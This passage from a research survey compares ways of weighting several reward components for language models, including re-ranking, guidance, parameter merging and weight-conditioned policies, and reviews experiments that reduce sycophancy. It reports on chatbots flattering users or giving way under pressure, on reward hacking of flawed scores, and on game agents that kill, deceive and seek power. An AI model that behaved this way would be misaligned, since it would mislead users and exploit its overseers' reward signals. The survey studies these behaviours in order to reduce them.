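| Method | Needed beforehand | Extra work during generation | Limit on what it can produce |
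|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Components | N replies, each scored by every component | Replies in the sample |
| Token-level guidance | Components that can score partial replies | Scoring of candidate tokens at every step | Tokens the policy finds plausible |
| Multi-objective decoding | A policy for each component | Every policy runs at every step | With positive weights, tokens that no policy rules out |
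| CAGE | Token-level reward models | Scoring, then a game to solve at every step | The 50 most probable tokens |
| REAR with best-of-N | A preference in words | 16 replies, with one more pass over each | Replies in the sample |
| Property conditioning | A model trained on labelled properties | One pass per property list at every step | The most probable tokens, up to 95% of the total probability |

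The work in the third column is repeated for every reply, whereas retraining happens once. For a chatbot with many users, best-of-16 could soon use more compute than another training run. Re-ranking makes more sense for testing weights before a training run, or for rare prompts where sycophancy does the most harm.

Token-level methods can produce replies that best-of-N would almost never find. Suppose a good correction depends on three choices of wording, each with a probability of 10%. The policy makes all three in one reply in a thousand. If guidance raises each probability to 50%, the policy makes all three in one reply in eight. However, this steers the policy toward text it has had less training on, where the scores may also be less reliable.

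Training can raise the reward further than guidance can. For the reward that favoured heavy, drug-like molecules, reinforcement learning reached 2.84, while guidance never exceeded 0.59. In several such cases, the trained model had found valid molecules unlike any in its training data. Peysakhovich and Berman could not decide whether to call this reward hacking or legitimate optimisation. The narrower range of inference-time methods limits them but also gives them some protection against reward hacking.

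### Does stronger selection exploit errors in the scores?

Selecting among N answers is as prone to over-optimisation as training is, and a larger N or a larger weight makes it worse. Weak selection, however, leaves the base model's habits in place.

As a compromise, Wang, Lin and colleagues exaggerate the user's preferences within a limit. In their example, a base model gives a politically slanted reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user assigns these replies rewards of 1 and 2, respectively. With β = 1, the slanted reply still appears 77% of the time. Changing the rewards to 0 and 3 reduces this to 31%. Because unlimited exaggeration risks exploitation, they require every reward to lie between 0 and a bound B.

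The best reward within this bound provably gives B to every reply whose original score is above some threshold and 0 to every reply below it. For each prompt, this threshold equals the average original score of the replies that the resulting policy would produce. In practice, the method estimates the threshold from ten sampled replies and uses a smooth step instead of a sharp one. The ratio of one reply's probability to another's can then grow by at most a factor of exp(βB), however extreme their original scores.

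The shaped reward raised the average original score in all six comparisons with the unshaped version, for example from 3.26 to 3.40 for ARGS on one dataset. With ARGS, shaping added about 0.03 seconds to replies that took 14 seconds. GPT-4 judged the shaped replies at least as good as the unshaped ones about 67% of the time. Ties count as successes, however, so two equally good methods would each score 67% if they tied a third of the time.

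The proof also assumes that the original score measures what the user wants. The example below shows what can happen when it doesn't, using the earlier candour component, which scores corrections at 1, most false agreement at 0 and a few eloquent falsehoods at 3. Strength in this example is β times the added weight for the original score, and β times B for the threshold reward.

| Strength | Share that agrees, original score | Share that agrees, threshold reward |
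|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 39% |
| 1 | 52% | 30% |
| 2 | 85% | 62% |

At moderate strength the threshold reward works well because an eloquent falsehood receives no more reward than a plain correction. At a strength of 2, the threshold rises above 1, so the corrections receive nothing and only the eloquent falsehoods receive B. The bound limits the damage, but mistaken high scores are still rewarded the same as deserved ones.

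Wang, Lin and colleagues shape a single reward. If a reward has several components, a developer could bound each one before applying the weights. A faulty component with weight w could then change the odds between two replies by a factor of at most exp(βwB), regardless of the other components' values.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino address the errors more directly, by fitting the weights to known answers. They paired a vision-language model with an artificial reward whose accuracy they could set, and tested it on multiple-choice questions about images. When the reward picked the right answer less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate for random guessing, the fitted weight became negative, so the reward's preference for an answer became useful evidence against it. Fitting the weight took 200 questions with known answers. Such answers already exist for false beliefs about medicine or history,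 but somebody would have to supply the judgements for excessive praise of a poem.

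## Can trained policies be reused at weights they were not trained for?

Calculating a trained policy's score at new weights takes a few multiplications. Getting a policy that scores well at those weights is harder and usually requires preparation during the original training.

### Scoring a stored policy at any weights

Suppose a policy averages 0.88 on pleasantness and 0.24 on candour over a set of test prompts. At any weights, its average total reward is 0.88 times the pleasantness weight plus 0.24 times the candour weight. Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025), in *AMOR*, give the same rule for tasks with many steps, where each component adds up over the whole task:

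J(π) = w₁J₁(π) + … + wₙJₙ(π)

Here Jᵢ(π) is the average total of component i under policy π. The rule is exact for a fixed policy. The KL penalty is one more component, with a weight of −1/β. A developer who stores these averages once can therefore score the policy at any weighting.

The table does this for the three replies to the flu patient, with a pleasantness weight of 2 and β = 1. The last row shows what a policy trained for each candour weight would score.

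| Policy | Pleasantness | Candour | KL | Score at candour weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.36 | 1.86 | 2.36 | 3.86 |
| Trained at candour weight 0 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 1.59 | 1.83 | 2.08 | 2.81 |
| Trained at candour weight 5 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 1.28 | 2.26 | 5.20 |
| Retrained for each weight | varies | varies | varies | 1.59 | 1.94 | 2.53 | 5.20 |

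At a candour weight of 2, the best stored policy is the reference, which has had no reward training and agrees with the flu patient 50% of the time. A policy trained for that weight would agree 29% of the time and score 0.17 higher. Choosing among the stored policies can't produce that behaviour because none of them has it.

The stored scores also give an upper limit on how much a new training run could gain. Each policy's score is a straight line in the candour weight. The best possible score at each weight is the highest of these lines, so it is convex and can't rise above the straight line from 1.59 at weight 0 to 5.20 at weight 5. That line passes through 3.03 at weight 2, so the developer knows in advance that retraining for that weight would gain at most 0.67 over the reference. This assumes that the two trained policies are the best possible at their own weights, which real training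 only approximates.

The same record can include each stored policy's rate of false agreement, the unwanted trait. This rate doesn't depend on the weights used to score the policy, so one measurement per policy is enough.

### Combining stored policies step by step

Using one stored policy for a whole conversation wastes some of what the others learned. In 2017, André Barreto and colleagues proposed combining them at each step with the help of successor features. A successor feature is the average total of one component that follows from taking a certain action now and letting a certain stored policy continue. For action a in situation s, with policy i continuing, the value at new weights is

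Qᵢ(s, a) = w₁ψᵢ₁(s, a) + … + wₙψᵢₙ(s, a)

where ψᵢ₁ to ψᵢₙ are policy i's successor features for the n components. Generalised policy improvement gives each action the value it has under whichever stored policy would continue best, and then takes the action with the highest value. Barreto and colleagues proved that, if the successor features are accurate, the result is at least as good as every stored policy.

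Suppose a chatbot has a two-turn conversation with a user. In either turn, it can flatter the user, which scores 10 on pleasantness and 0 on candour, or be blunt, which scores 0 on pleasantness and 10 on candour. It can also be tactful, which scores 6 on both. In the first turn only, it can ask a question, which scores 4 on both and lets it give a tailored explanation in the second turn that scores 9 on both. One stored policy always flatters, which is best when all the weight is on pleasantness, and the other is always blunt, which is best when all the weight is on candour. With no KL penalty and weights of 0.5 each, both policies get a weighted total of 10 for the conversation.

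| First reply | Value if a stored policy continues | Value with the best continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering or blunt | 10 | 11 |
| Tactful | 11 | 12 |
| A question | 9 | 13 |

Generalised policy improvement chooses the tactful reply, because 11 is the highest value in the middle column. In the second turn a tactful reply is worth 6 and the others 5, so the method chooses it again and scores 12 in total. This beats both stored policies, although neither is ever tactful. Asking a question first and then giving the explanation would have scored 13, but the method does not find this sequence because neither stored policy would follow the question with the explanation.

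For a language model, every token is an action, so this approach needs a prediction for each combination of reward component, stored policy and candidate token. Controlled Decoding trains such a predictor for one policy. With a dozen components and several policies, generating each reply would take a lot of computation.

### Averaging parameters

Parameter merging produces a single model that costs no more to run than an ordinary one. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, merge the parameters θ₁ to θₙ of policies trained on one reward each:

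θ = λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ

The coefficients λ add up to one. A developer can set them equal to the new reward weights, or try several values on test prompts and keep the best.

It is surprising that merging models this way works, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues rely on two main working hypotheses. The first is that, on every reward, the merged model scores at least as well as the corresponding average of the original models' scores. The second is that the merged models make up the Pareto front. They prove that both hold approximately for a simplified case with quadratic rewards, which they consider realistic when the models' parameters stay close together, as they do when the models start from the same pre-trained model. The first hypothesis fails for networks trained from scratch.

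In tests with a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, merging two policies produced a front of about the same shape as many separate training runs at different reward weights. Each front was scored by the area between it and an ideal point, so smaller is better. On news summaries, the merged models scored 0.367 and the separate runs 0.340. On summaries of Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. In a simulation of a walking humanoid, a policy trained on the equally weighted reward did slightly better than any merged policy.

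### A case where the merge misses

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show with a small example why merging specialists can fail. The model has only two parameters, x and y, and the rewards are

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The best model for r₁ alone is (1, 1), and the best for r₂ alone is (3, −1). At equal weights, the ordinary merge averages these to (2, 0), but the best model is (2, −0.6). r₂ is four times as sensitive to y as r₁, so a good compromise puts y much closer to −1 than to 1. Averaging the parameters doesn't account for this difference. If both rewards were equally sensitive to y, the merge would be exact.

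Xie and colleagues instead train two models on mixtures of the rewards, one with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and the other with 0.6 and 0.4. The models end up at (2.2, −0.71) and (1.8, −0.45), and their average is almost exactly right.

| Model | x | y | Shortfall in the equally weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Equal average of the specialists | 2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Best average of the specialists | 2.43 | −0.43 | 0.26 |
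| Equal average of the models trained on mixtures | 2 | −0.58 | 0.0006 |

The ordinary merge, with rewards of −2 and −5, is off the Pareto front. Training directly with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would give −1.96 and −4.13, which is better on both rewards. Trying different merging coefficients removes most of the shortfall and requires scoring a few more merged models, so a developer who has only specialists should at least do that.

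For language models, Xie and colleagues train each model with 60%, 70% or 80% of the weight on one reward and the rest divided among the others. They choose the percentage by running a fifth of the training at each setting. To reach new weights, they merge the models using the coefficients that combine the training weights into the desired ones. With Llama-2-7B and rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, the merged models reached a hypervolume of 1.24, compared with 1.06 for merging specialists and 1.08 for multi-objective decoding.

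Part of this gain may come from a step after merging, in which Xie and colleagues move the parameters further from the reference policy by a distance they tune on validation data. This has much the same effect as stronger optimisation, which could raise the scores by itself.

### How close does merging come to direct training?

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) compared merging with training directly at the target weights. They trained Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness using the method of Zhou and colleagues, with a separate run for each weighting. They trained a fine set of six models, with helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and a coarse set with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. They also trained models at five target weights, from 0.1 to 0.9.

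For each target, they either picked the trained model with the nearest weight or merged the target's two neighbours from the fine set. One public reward model scored the answers for helpfulness, and another scored how harmful they were. The gaps below are average absolute differences from the directly trained model, excluding the target of 0.5, which was already in the coarse set.

| Method | Helpfulness gap | Harmfulness gap | Combined gap |
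|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest model, coarse set | 2.01 | 2.79 | 2.40 |
| Nearest model, fine set | 1.06 | 2.32 | 1.69 |
| Merging two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.14 |

Merging came closest to direct training overall, but neither method matched it reliably. Tsoi and Dönmez detected no difference from the directly trained model in five of ten comparisons for the merged model and in two of ten for the nearest model in the fine set.

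However, a gap from direct training is not necessarily a loss, as the individual scores make clear.

| Helpfulness weight | Helpfulness, direct | Helpfulness, merged | Harmfulness, direct | Harmfulness, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 2.53 | −0.29 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 5.54 | 4.37 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 3.51 | 7.94 | 8.09 |
| 0.7 | 3.54 | 5.09 | 10.58 | 10.86 |
| 0.9 | 4.75 | 6.81 | 11.97 | 12.42 |

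At a weight of 0.3, the merged model was both more helpful and less harmful than the model trained for that weight. If a model's score is its helpfulness times the helpfulness weight, minus its harmfulness times the remaining weight, the merged model scores higher at four of the five target weights, all but 0.5. This score leaves out the KL penalty, and the graders' scales may not match those used in training. But it suggests that some of the gap exists because direct training didn't reach the best possible score for its target weights.

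The direct runs also look noisy. The model trained at 0.7 was less helpful than the one trained at 0.6, and the model trained at 0.9 was less helpful than the one trained at 0.8. Merged models always scored between their two neighbours, so they could not match a direct model that fell outside that range. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model only once, so they could not tell how much the results vary with the random seed. If two runs at the same weight differ by a point or more, much of the gap between merged and direct models is no larger than the difference between two direct runs.

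They also tested only seven-billion-parameter models and only merges halfway between two neighbours. All the scores came from reward models. Long and repetitive answers distorted such scores in the other half of their paper, which is about predicting which objectives conflict.

### Training one policy for every weighting

With a weight-conditioned policy, the developer doesn't need to merge anything. Alegre and colleagues built one, called AMOR, to control simulated characters and a two-legged robot that copy recorded human movements. Six of AMOR's seven reward terms measure how closely the character follows different aspects of the movement, such as foot position or speed, and the seventh rewards smoothness.

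At the start of each simulated episode, the algorithm draws seven non-negative weights that add up to one, uniformly at random. The policy receives these weights along with the character's current state and the movement to copy. After each action, the simulator returns seven rewards. A second network, the critic, predicts the future total of each reward under the policy, much like successor features. The differences between an action's results and the critic's predictions are seven "advantages". The algorithm multiplies these by the episode's weights, adds them up, and makes actions with a high total more likely at those weights. The rest of the algorithm is PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method.

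Training took about five days per character on one graphics card, with 8,192 simulations running in parallel. Alegre and colleagues then tested the policy with 8,192 random weightings on each of three movements. None of the results was worse than another on all seven rewards, so the policy had learned a range of trade-offs. However, an ordinary policy trained only for equal weights learned faster at those weights and was still somewhat ahead when training stopped.

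With equal weights, the robot's joints jittered much more during dancing than the simulation had predicted. Raising the weight on smoothness reduced the jitter without retraining. For a double pirouette, the operators changed the weights during the movement, favoring speed at the start so that the robot could spin and smoothness at the end. Finding these settings took about one day, whereas retraining for each attempt would have taken five. The robot managed the double pirouette, which an earlier controller with fixed weights could not do.

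This worked partly because the operators could see and hear the jitter, so they could judge whether the robot had improved without relying on the smoothness reward. Sycophancy is harder to notice in a handful of conversations, so a developer tuning a chatbot would need a test set to measure it.

Alegre and colleagues also trained a second policy to choose the weights from moment to moment, rewarding it for movements that a classifier can't distinguish from the recordings. This reduced the average error in the simulated character's joint angles from 10.02 to 9.55 degrees.

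### Language models that accept weights

*Conditioned Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) combines this kind of training with parameter merging. The model keeps a separate copy of some of its parameters for each reward. At every training step, the algorithm draws random reward weights, averages the copies in proportion to them, samples a response from the merged model, and updates the parameters according to the weighted reward. The copies therefore learn to work well when merged, whereas rewarded soups merges policies that were trained separately. The algorithm also varies the KL penalty during training, so a user can later change the optimisation strength as well as the reward weights.

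Wang and colleagues tested this method mainly on news summaries, using T5 models with 220 million parameters. With three rewards, the method consistently beat rewarded soups at intermediate weights. Rewarded soups did better when a single reward had all the weight, because they then use a policy trained for that reward. Copying only the attention layers worked nearly as well as copying the whole model and needed only 20% of the extra memory. Wang and colleagues also prove that combining separately trained policies comes close to the best trade-offs when those policies are similar enough, but can fail when they are not.

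Putting the reward weights in the prompt avoids extra copies of the model. In tests by Wang and colleagues, however, a model prompted with the weights took about 60,000 training steps to respond to them properly, compared with 10,000 for merged copies, and covered a narrower range of trade-offs. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from prompts with a different training method. The model writes two responses to a prompt that includes the weights, reward models score both, and training makes the response with the higher weighted total more likely. Merged specialists trained the same way scored higher on each single reward, but the model trained at many weights offered better compromises.

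He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, also put the weights in the prompt. Using a single graphics card, they trained Llama models on two rewards at eleven settings, from all the weight on one to all the weight on the other. Their method also trains the model to bring its average rewards close to the numbers in the prompt, for example near 0.3 and 0.7 when the weights are 0.3 and 0.7. Because the numbers are partly targets, the formula for the ideal policy under a weighted sum doesn't fully describe the result.

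With rewards for humour and helpfulness, the model trained by He and colleagues reached a hypervolume of 14.2, compared with 6.1 for rewarded soups. With harmlessness and helpfulness, the difference was smaller, at 10.2 against 8.9. Raising a weight consistently moved the balance of the rewards in the expected direction. They also tried four random sets of weights that were not used in training, all between the extremes that were, and found no obvious drop in quality.

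In *Merge and Guide*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that language models are bad at noticing small numerical differences in a prompt, and that merging models is imprecise because the path from parameters to text is long and complex. Their follow-up to *Bone Soups* therefore merges the models and then also guides the choice of each token.

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, use a single language model for several policies. Their method, PRISM, gives the model a different learned prefix for each reward, plus one for a "negative" policy trained to produce responses that fail on any of the rewards. For each token, it adds the reward policies' scores, each multiplied by its weight, and subtracts a multiple of the negative policy's score. The combined policy generates the responses used in training, so this method also trains the policies to work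 in combination.

In tests of science questions, tool use, and helpfulness and safety, PRISM did better overall than training on combined rewards. On science questions, it beat the best alternative by 17.8 points for one model with 1.5 billion parameters, but by only 0.6 points for a model with three billion.

The evidence that its weights can be changed afterwards is weaker. Liang and colleagues tried three settings on a tool-use test, each giving a different reward a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each. Each reward scored highest when it had the largest weight, but the effects were small. Correctness peaked at 31.5%, compared with 31.1% in the main results for the same part of the test. Correct formatting peaked at 98.1%, below the 99.3% in the main results.

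### Weights outside the range used in training

A weight-conditioned policy learns most about the weights that are sampled most often in training. Under uniform sampling with seven components, as in AMOR, a particular weight exceeds one half in only one episode out of 64. With Williams's 13 components, it does so in one out of 4,096. AMOR still got enough of these episodes because it ran thousands of simulations at once. A language model trained with 13 components on tens of thousands of prompts would get only a handful of examples in which avoiding sycophancy had more than half the weight.

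A developer can change the sampling to suit the intended use. Gupta and colleagues draw weights from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how balanced the weights tend to be. At α = 1 the sampling is uniform, lower values favour extreme weights, and higher values favour balanced ones. The best value was 1 for helpfulness and harmlessness, but 0.7 for a summarisation task. Someone who expects to adjust only the sycophancy weight could keep the others near their fitted values and use all of the training to vary that one.

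A policy has to extrapolate when the weights are outside its training range. The two quadratic rewards show how quickly the errors can grow. The table gives the shortfall from the best possible total, using the same two pairs of models as before.

| Weights on r₁ and r₂ | Merged specialists | Merged models trained on mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.0006 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
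| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 1.2 and −0.2 | 5.2 | 8.7 |

The two models trained on mixtures were trained with weights on r₁ of 0.4 and 0.6. Reaching 0.8 requires merging them with coefficients of 2 and −1, which extrapolates beyond the range between them. The shortfall there is still small, but it is a hundred times as large as in the middle. At weights of 1 and 0, the merge does much worse than the specialist for r₁. Training on mixtures therefore helps in the middle of the range but makes the extremes harder to reach.

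In the last row the weight on r₂ has changed sign, and both merges fail badly. The best y is now 5, but the merged specialists have a y of 1.4 and the other merge has 0.3. If the weight on r₂ falls to −⅓ and the weight on r₁ rises to 1⅓, there is no best model, because the total keeps growing as y increases. A KL penalty would prevent this in a language model, but the best policy could still be very different from any policy in the merge. The merge by Shi and colleagues that only repeated one word also used a negative weight.

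A weight-conditioned policy has a similar weakness. If it was trained only on weights between zero and one, its training doesn't determine how it will respond to a prompt with a weight of −0.3. It might treat the number as 0.3 or ignore it.

This matters for Williams's proposal, which may involve changing the sign of a weight. If a developer has trained policies only at sycophancy weights of −0.2 and 0, a weight of +0.2 lies outside their range. Training one more policy at +0.3 would bring +0.2 within the range, so the developer could interpolate. For a weight-conditioned policy, the developer could include the sycophancy component twice, once with its scores reversed. The policy would then learn from examples where sycophancy is rewarded and others where it is penalised, and the developer could later switch from one to the other by moving weight between the two copies.

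## Has re-weighting reduced unwanted traits in experiments?

Yes, but in most of the successful experiments, researchers first had to build a new detector for the trait. Williams wanted to correct an existing weight but never tested the idea. In the experiments closest to that idea, researchers either chose among a finished model's replies or retrained a model with different weights on the same reward components.

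### Putting a weight on a sycophancy score

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, left the policy alone and changed the reward that selects its replies. They took a finished preference model and trained a probe, a single-layer classifier that reads the preference model's internal activity and outputs a sycophancy score. Their new reward for a reply y is

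R(y) − λS(y)

where R is the original reward, S is the probe's score and λ is its weight. At λ = 0, this is the ordinary preference model.

To set λ, they had the open chatbot OpenChat-3.5 write 32 comments on each poem in a calibration set. They measured how much R and S varied among comments on the same poem, and chose λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward. For example, if the standard deviation is 2 for R and 3 for S, λ is 0.5.

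They then used best-of-N on 300 poems, with N up to 32. To measure sycophancy, they asked for comments on each poem three times: once with no opinion from the user, once after the user said they liked it, and once after the user said they disliked it. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. The "positivity gap" is the percentage of poems that got a more positive comment when the user liked them than when the user gave no opinion, minus the percentage that got a more positive comment when the user disliked them than when the user gave no opinion. The gap is zero for a model that ignores the user's taste. Starling-LM, another chatbot they measured, had a gap of 63 points (70% minus 7%).

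With UltraRM, a preference model trained partly on human choices, the gap widened as N grew. Adding the penalty reversed this, so the comments became less sycophantic as N grew. With Starling-RM, a preference model trained only on AI judgements, the original reward already narrowed the gap, and the penalty narrowed it further.

GPT-4 judged the tone of the comments without using the probe, so the trait measure is independent of the component. But a smaller gap does not necessarily mean better comments, because a chatbot that commented blandly on every poem would have no gap. The probe's training data included 92 comments on poems that the user liked or disliked, and the examples labelled non-sycophantic were neutral in tone. Papadatos and Freedman did not measure the quality of the comments, and left any loss in performance to future work.

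The probe needed a small set of new data, about 400 labelled examples. After that, raising λ from 0 to a positive value required no more labels and no training. Williams's system already had a sycophancy component, so the same experiment there would have required only changing the weight. Papadatos and Freedman tried only one positive value of λ for each preference model, so their results don't show how the effect depends on the size of the weight.

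### Retraining with one weight at zero

Two projects from 2026 retrained a model several times with the same reward components but different weights. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, each prompt contains a question, some evidence and a message from a user who insists on one answer. For a question about universal basic income, one version of the evidence supports the policy and the other opposes it. The user always favours the policy, and claims to be a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate. The model should follow the evidence regardless of who the user claims to be.

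The reward has five terms. A small language model computes most of them by estimating whether one text supports or contradicts another. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on answers it had given without pressure, then trained it with GRPO. For Llama-3.1 8B, they repeated the GRPO stage with each term removed in turn, which is the same as setting its weight to zero.

| Term removed | What the term does | Measure that changed most | All five terms | Term removed |
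|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | Rewards not contradicting the answer given without pressure | Drift between low and high pressure (lower is better) | 0.031 | 0.155 |
| Context fidelity | Rewards supporting the answer that the same evidence produced without pressure | Faithfulness to the evidence (higher is better) | 0.182 | 0.093 |
| Position consistency | Rewards taking the evidence's side when it contradicts the user | Difference between answers to opposing evidence (higher is better) | 0.421 | 0.243 |
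| Agreement penalty | Penalises hedging and endorsing the user's claim | Hedging and agreement (lower is better) | 0 | 0.287 |
| Factual correctness | Rewards matching the answer given without pressure in maths and physics | Faithfulness to the evidence (higher is better) | 0.182 | 0.152 |

None of the other measures changed by more than 0.017 when a term was removed. This suggests that a developer could adjust one of these weights with little effect on the other measures.

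The large changes in the table are less informative because the measures use the same small model as the reward and have similar formulas. By the covariance rule, a component's average score should fall when its weight falls, whether or not the component measures anything useful.

Before this training, Llama-3.1 had a drift of 0.030 on factual questions. The initial fine-tuning raised it to 0.143, and GRPO with all five terms brought it back to 0.031. Without the pressure-resistance term, drift stayed high after GRPO. So the term seems to have reversed the increase from fine-tuning without making this model more resistant to pressure on factual questions than it was originally.

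Two of the measures, faithfulness and the difference between answers, are also hard to interpret because the main text and an appendix define them differently. Under the appendix's definition, a high faithfulness score means the model ignored the evidence.

A simpler measure is how often a model keeps its position under pressure. Averaged over seven models (the abstract counts five), this rate rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on matters of opinion. The models had little room to improve. The largest gain was for Llama-3 on factual questions, from 88.8% to 92.9%.

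*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* describes a fuller test of different weights. Two of its three reward terms come from the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for rewarding honest answers when nobody knows the right one. The model answers a true-or-false question 64 times and each time predicts what percentage of people would answer "true". The information term rewards answers that are more common among the 64 than predicted. The prediction term rewards accurate predictions.

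Suppose 48 of the 64 responses are "false", but every response predicted that 60% would be. Each "false" then has an information score of ln(0.75/0.60), or 0.22, and each "true" has ln(0.25/0.40), or −0.47. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions about how a model forms its answers and with a large enough group, following the user scores lower on average than answering honestly.

The third term rewards correct answers, so it needs labels. The researchers trained SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, at six settings of the three weights. To measure sycophancy, they asked 100 test questions with and without a user's opinion and counted how often the answer changed. In separate training runs at the same weights, they used five-turn conversations and counted the turns before the model first gave way. The table shows changes from the original model, in percentage points except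 for the last column.

| Weights (information, prediction, correctness) | Flips, plain prompt | Accuracy with user's opinion, plain prompt | Flips, prompt used in training | Turns before first flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | −19.0 | +13 | −18.5 | +0.785 |
| 1, 2, 0 | −21.0 | +16 | −21.9 | +0.635 |
| 2, 1, 0 | −14.0 | +12 | −17.9 | +0.585 |
| 0, 1, 0 | −13.6 | +11 | −20.9 | +0.535 |
| 0, 0, 1 | −18.0 | +17 | −21.9 | +0.670 |
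| 1, 0, 0 | +24.5 | −29 | −24.0 | +0.470 |

With equal weights on the first two terms, flips fell from 23% to 4% with the plain prompt, and accuracy when the prompt included the user's opinion rose from 80% to 93%. Accuracy without the user's opinion fell by two points. Doubling either weight made no clear difference. The resulting flip rates, about 2% and 9%, differ from 4% by only a few questions, and each setting was trained only once.

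Setting the prediction weight to zero did far more damage. With the prompt used in training, the model gave the same answer to almost everything. A model that always answers "false" never flips, so this setting showed the largest improvement in flips, even though accuracy fell by 25 points. With the plain prompt, flips roughly doubled, to about 47%. The researchers had predicted trouble because the information term depends on the prediction term. It compares answers with the model's own predictions, and only the prediction term keeps those predictions accurate.

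The researchers were surprised that the prediction term on its own reduced flips by 14 points, since it doesn't depend on which answer a response gives. They suggest that the wording of the prompt may discourage agreement by itself, or that responses with good predictions also tend to have high information scores. They didn't test either explanation.

The six runs share the same starting model, questions and terms, so the differences between them come from the weights alone. This is the clearest evidence so far about re-weighting followed by retraining. The experiment also shows that re-weighting is not needed to get this result, because fine-tuning on labelled examples lowered flips to 1% with about an eightieth of the computation.

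### Do the improvements carry over?

The same truth-serum reward helped other models less. With equal weights and the plain prompt, flips rose slightly for Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3. They fell by nine points for Phi-3, but only at a checkpoint that the researchers selected by hand using the correct answers. Qwen3 had less room to improve because its flip rate started at 10%. In the five-turn conversations, all five models took longer to flip on average, and the improvement was statistically significant for three of them.

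The five-term reward did better on outside tests. SycophancyEval, a benchmark based on the work of Sharma and colleagues, includes questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. The training prompts included nothing similar. The share of sycophantic answers fell by 16 to 17 percentage points in each of the five models tested. Llama-3.1's rate fell from 71.5% to 55.0%, so the model still went along with the user more than half the time.

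Those five reductions are within one point of each other. With 200 questions per test, chance alone would usually make them differ by several points, so the result needs replication.

Improvements on the rest of SycophancyEval were smaller. The model gave way up to four points less often when the user asked "are you sure?", and bias in its feedback on the user's work shrank by two to seven points. On ELEPHANT, a benchmark of sycophancy in personal advice, two kinds of sycophancy fell by 11 to 18 points. The model did not get better at questioning a user's framing of a problem, or at avoiding moral sycophancy, such as siding with whoever describes a dispute. It also did not hold its position more firmly on matters of opinion when users mentioned the effort they had put into a view.

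One would expect these limits from a reward that targets appeals to authority. They also show why a single figure for "sycophancy" can mislead a developer who has re-weighted only one kind of it. Neither project tested whether the training weakened general skills such as writing or coding.

### Game points against good conduct

Text games offer a clearer view of the cost, since every choice has both a score and ethical labels. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark contains 134 such games, with labels for actions such as killing, stealing and deception. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, took agents trained only to win points and steered them without retraining. They first trained classifiers on labelled games to predict whether an action has a given ethical attribute. During play, they mixed two sets of probabilities:

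π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

Here P_agent is the trained agent's probability of choosing action a, and P_classifier is higher for actions the classifier rates as harmless. The weight α sets the classifier's influence.

The table compares steered agents with the original agent, an agent that chooses at random, and one retrained from scratch with a penalty for harmful actions. Points are a percentage of those available. The other columns are scaled so that the random agent scores 100, and lower is better.

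| Agent | Points | Killing | Deception | Physical harm | All violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.7 | 162 | 142 | 180 | 162 | 164 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 101 | 79 | 85 | 100 | 96 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 50 | 65 | 62 | 95 | 88 |
| Retrained with a penalty | 27.7 | 102 | 98 | 113 | 106 | 106 |
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents away from one attribute at a time. For example, the figures for killing come from agents steered away from killing. The last two columns are averages over agents steered away from different attributes.

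Steering clearly works on the targeted attributes, but the agent scores far fewer points. At α = 0.5, the steered agent keeps only a fifth of the original agent's points advantage over random play. The retrained agent keeps almost nine tenths and commits only slightly more violations in total. The case for steering is stronger when retraining is impossible or when one particular harm matters most.

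Part of the loss in points probably comes from the formula. Suppose neither of two actions is harmful, and the agent would choose the better one 90% of the time on its own. The classifier gives each action a probability of 50%, so at α = 0.5 the mixture chooses the better action only 70% of the time, and the agent loses points even though there was no harm to avoid. With a weighted sum of rewards, the equal scores for harmlessness would cancel out, and the agent would still choose the better action 90% of the time.

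Steering agents away from one harm sometimes encouraged another. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because deception is often the milder alternative to violence in the games. Mujtaba and colleagues also applied the method to the retrained agent with the opposite aim, and killing, deception and intent to harm rose nearly to the original agent's levels.

In *Inference-Time Value Alignment in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mustafa and colleagues mixed two trained policies instead of a policy and a classifier. They had a language model play the games with prompts that mentioned either only rewards or only morals, then trained one policy on each set of recordings. They used contrastive preference learning, which makes the actions in a preferred sequence more likely than those in a rejected one. A user can then set each policy's share of the mix during play.

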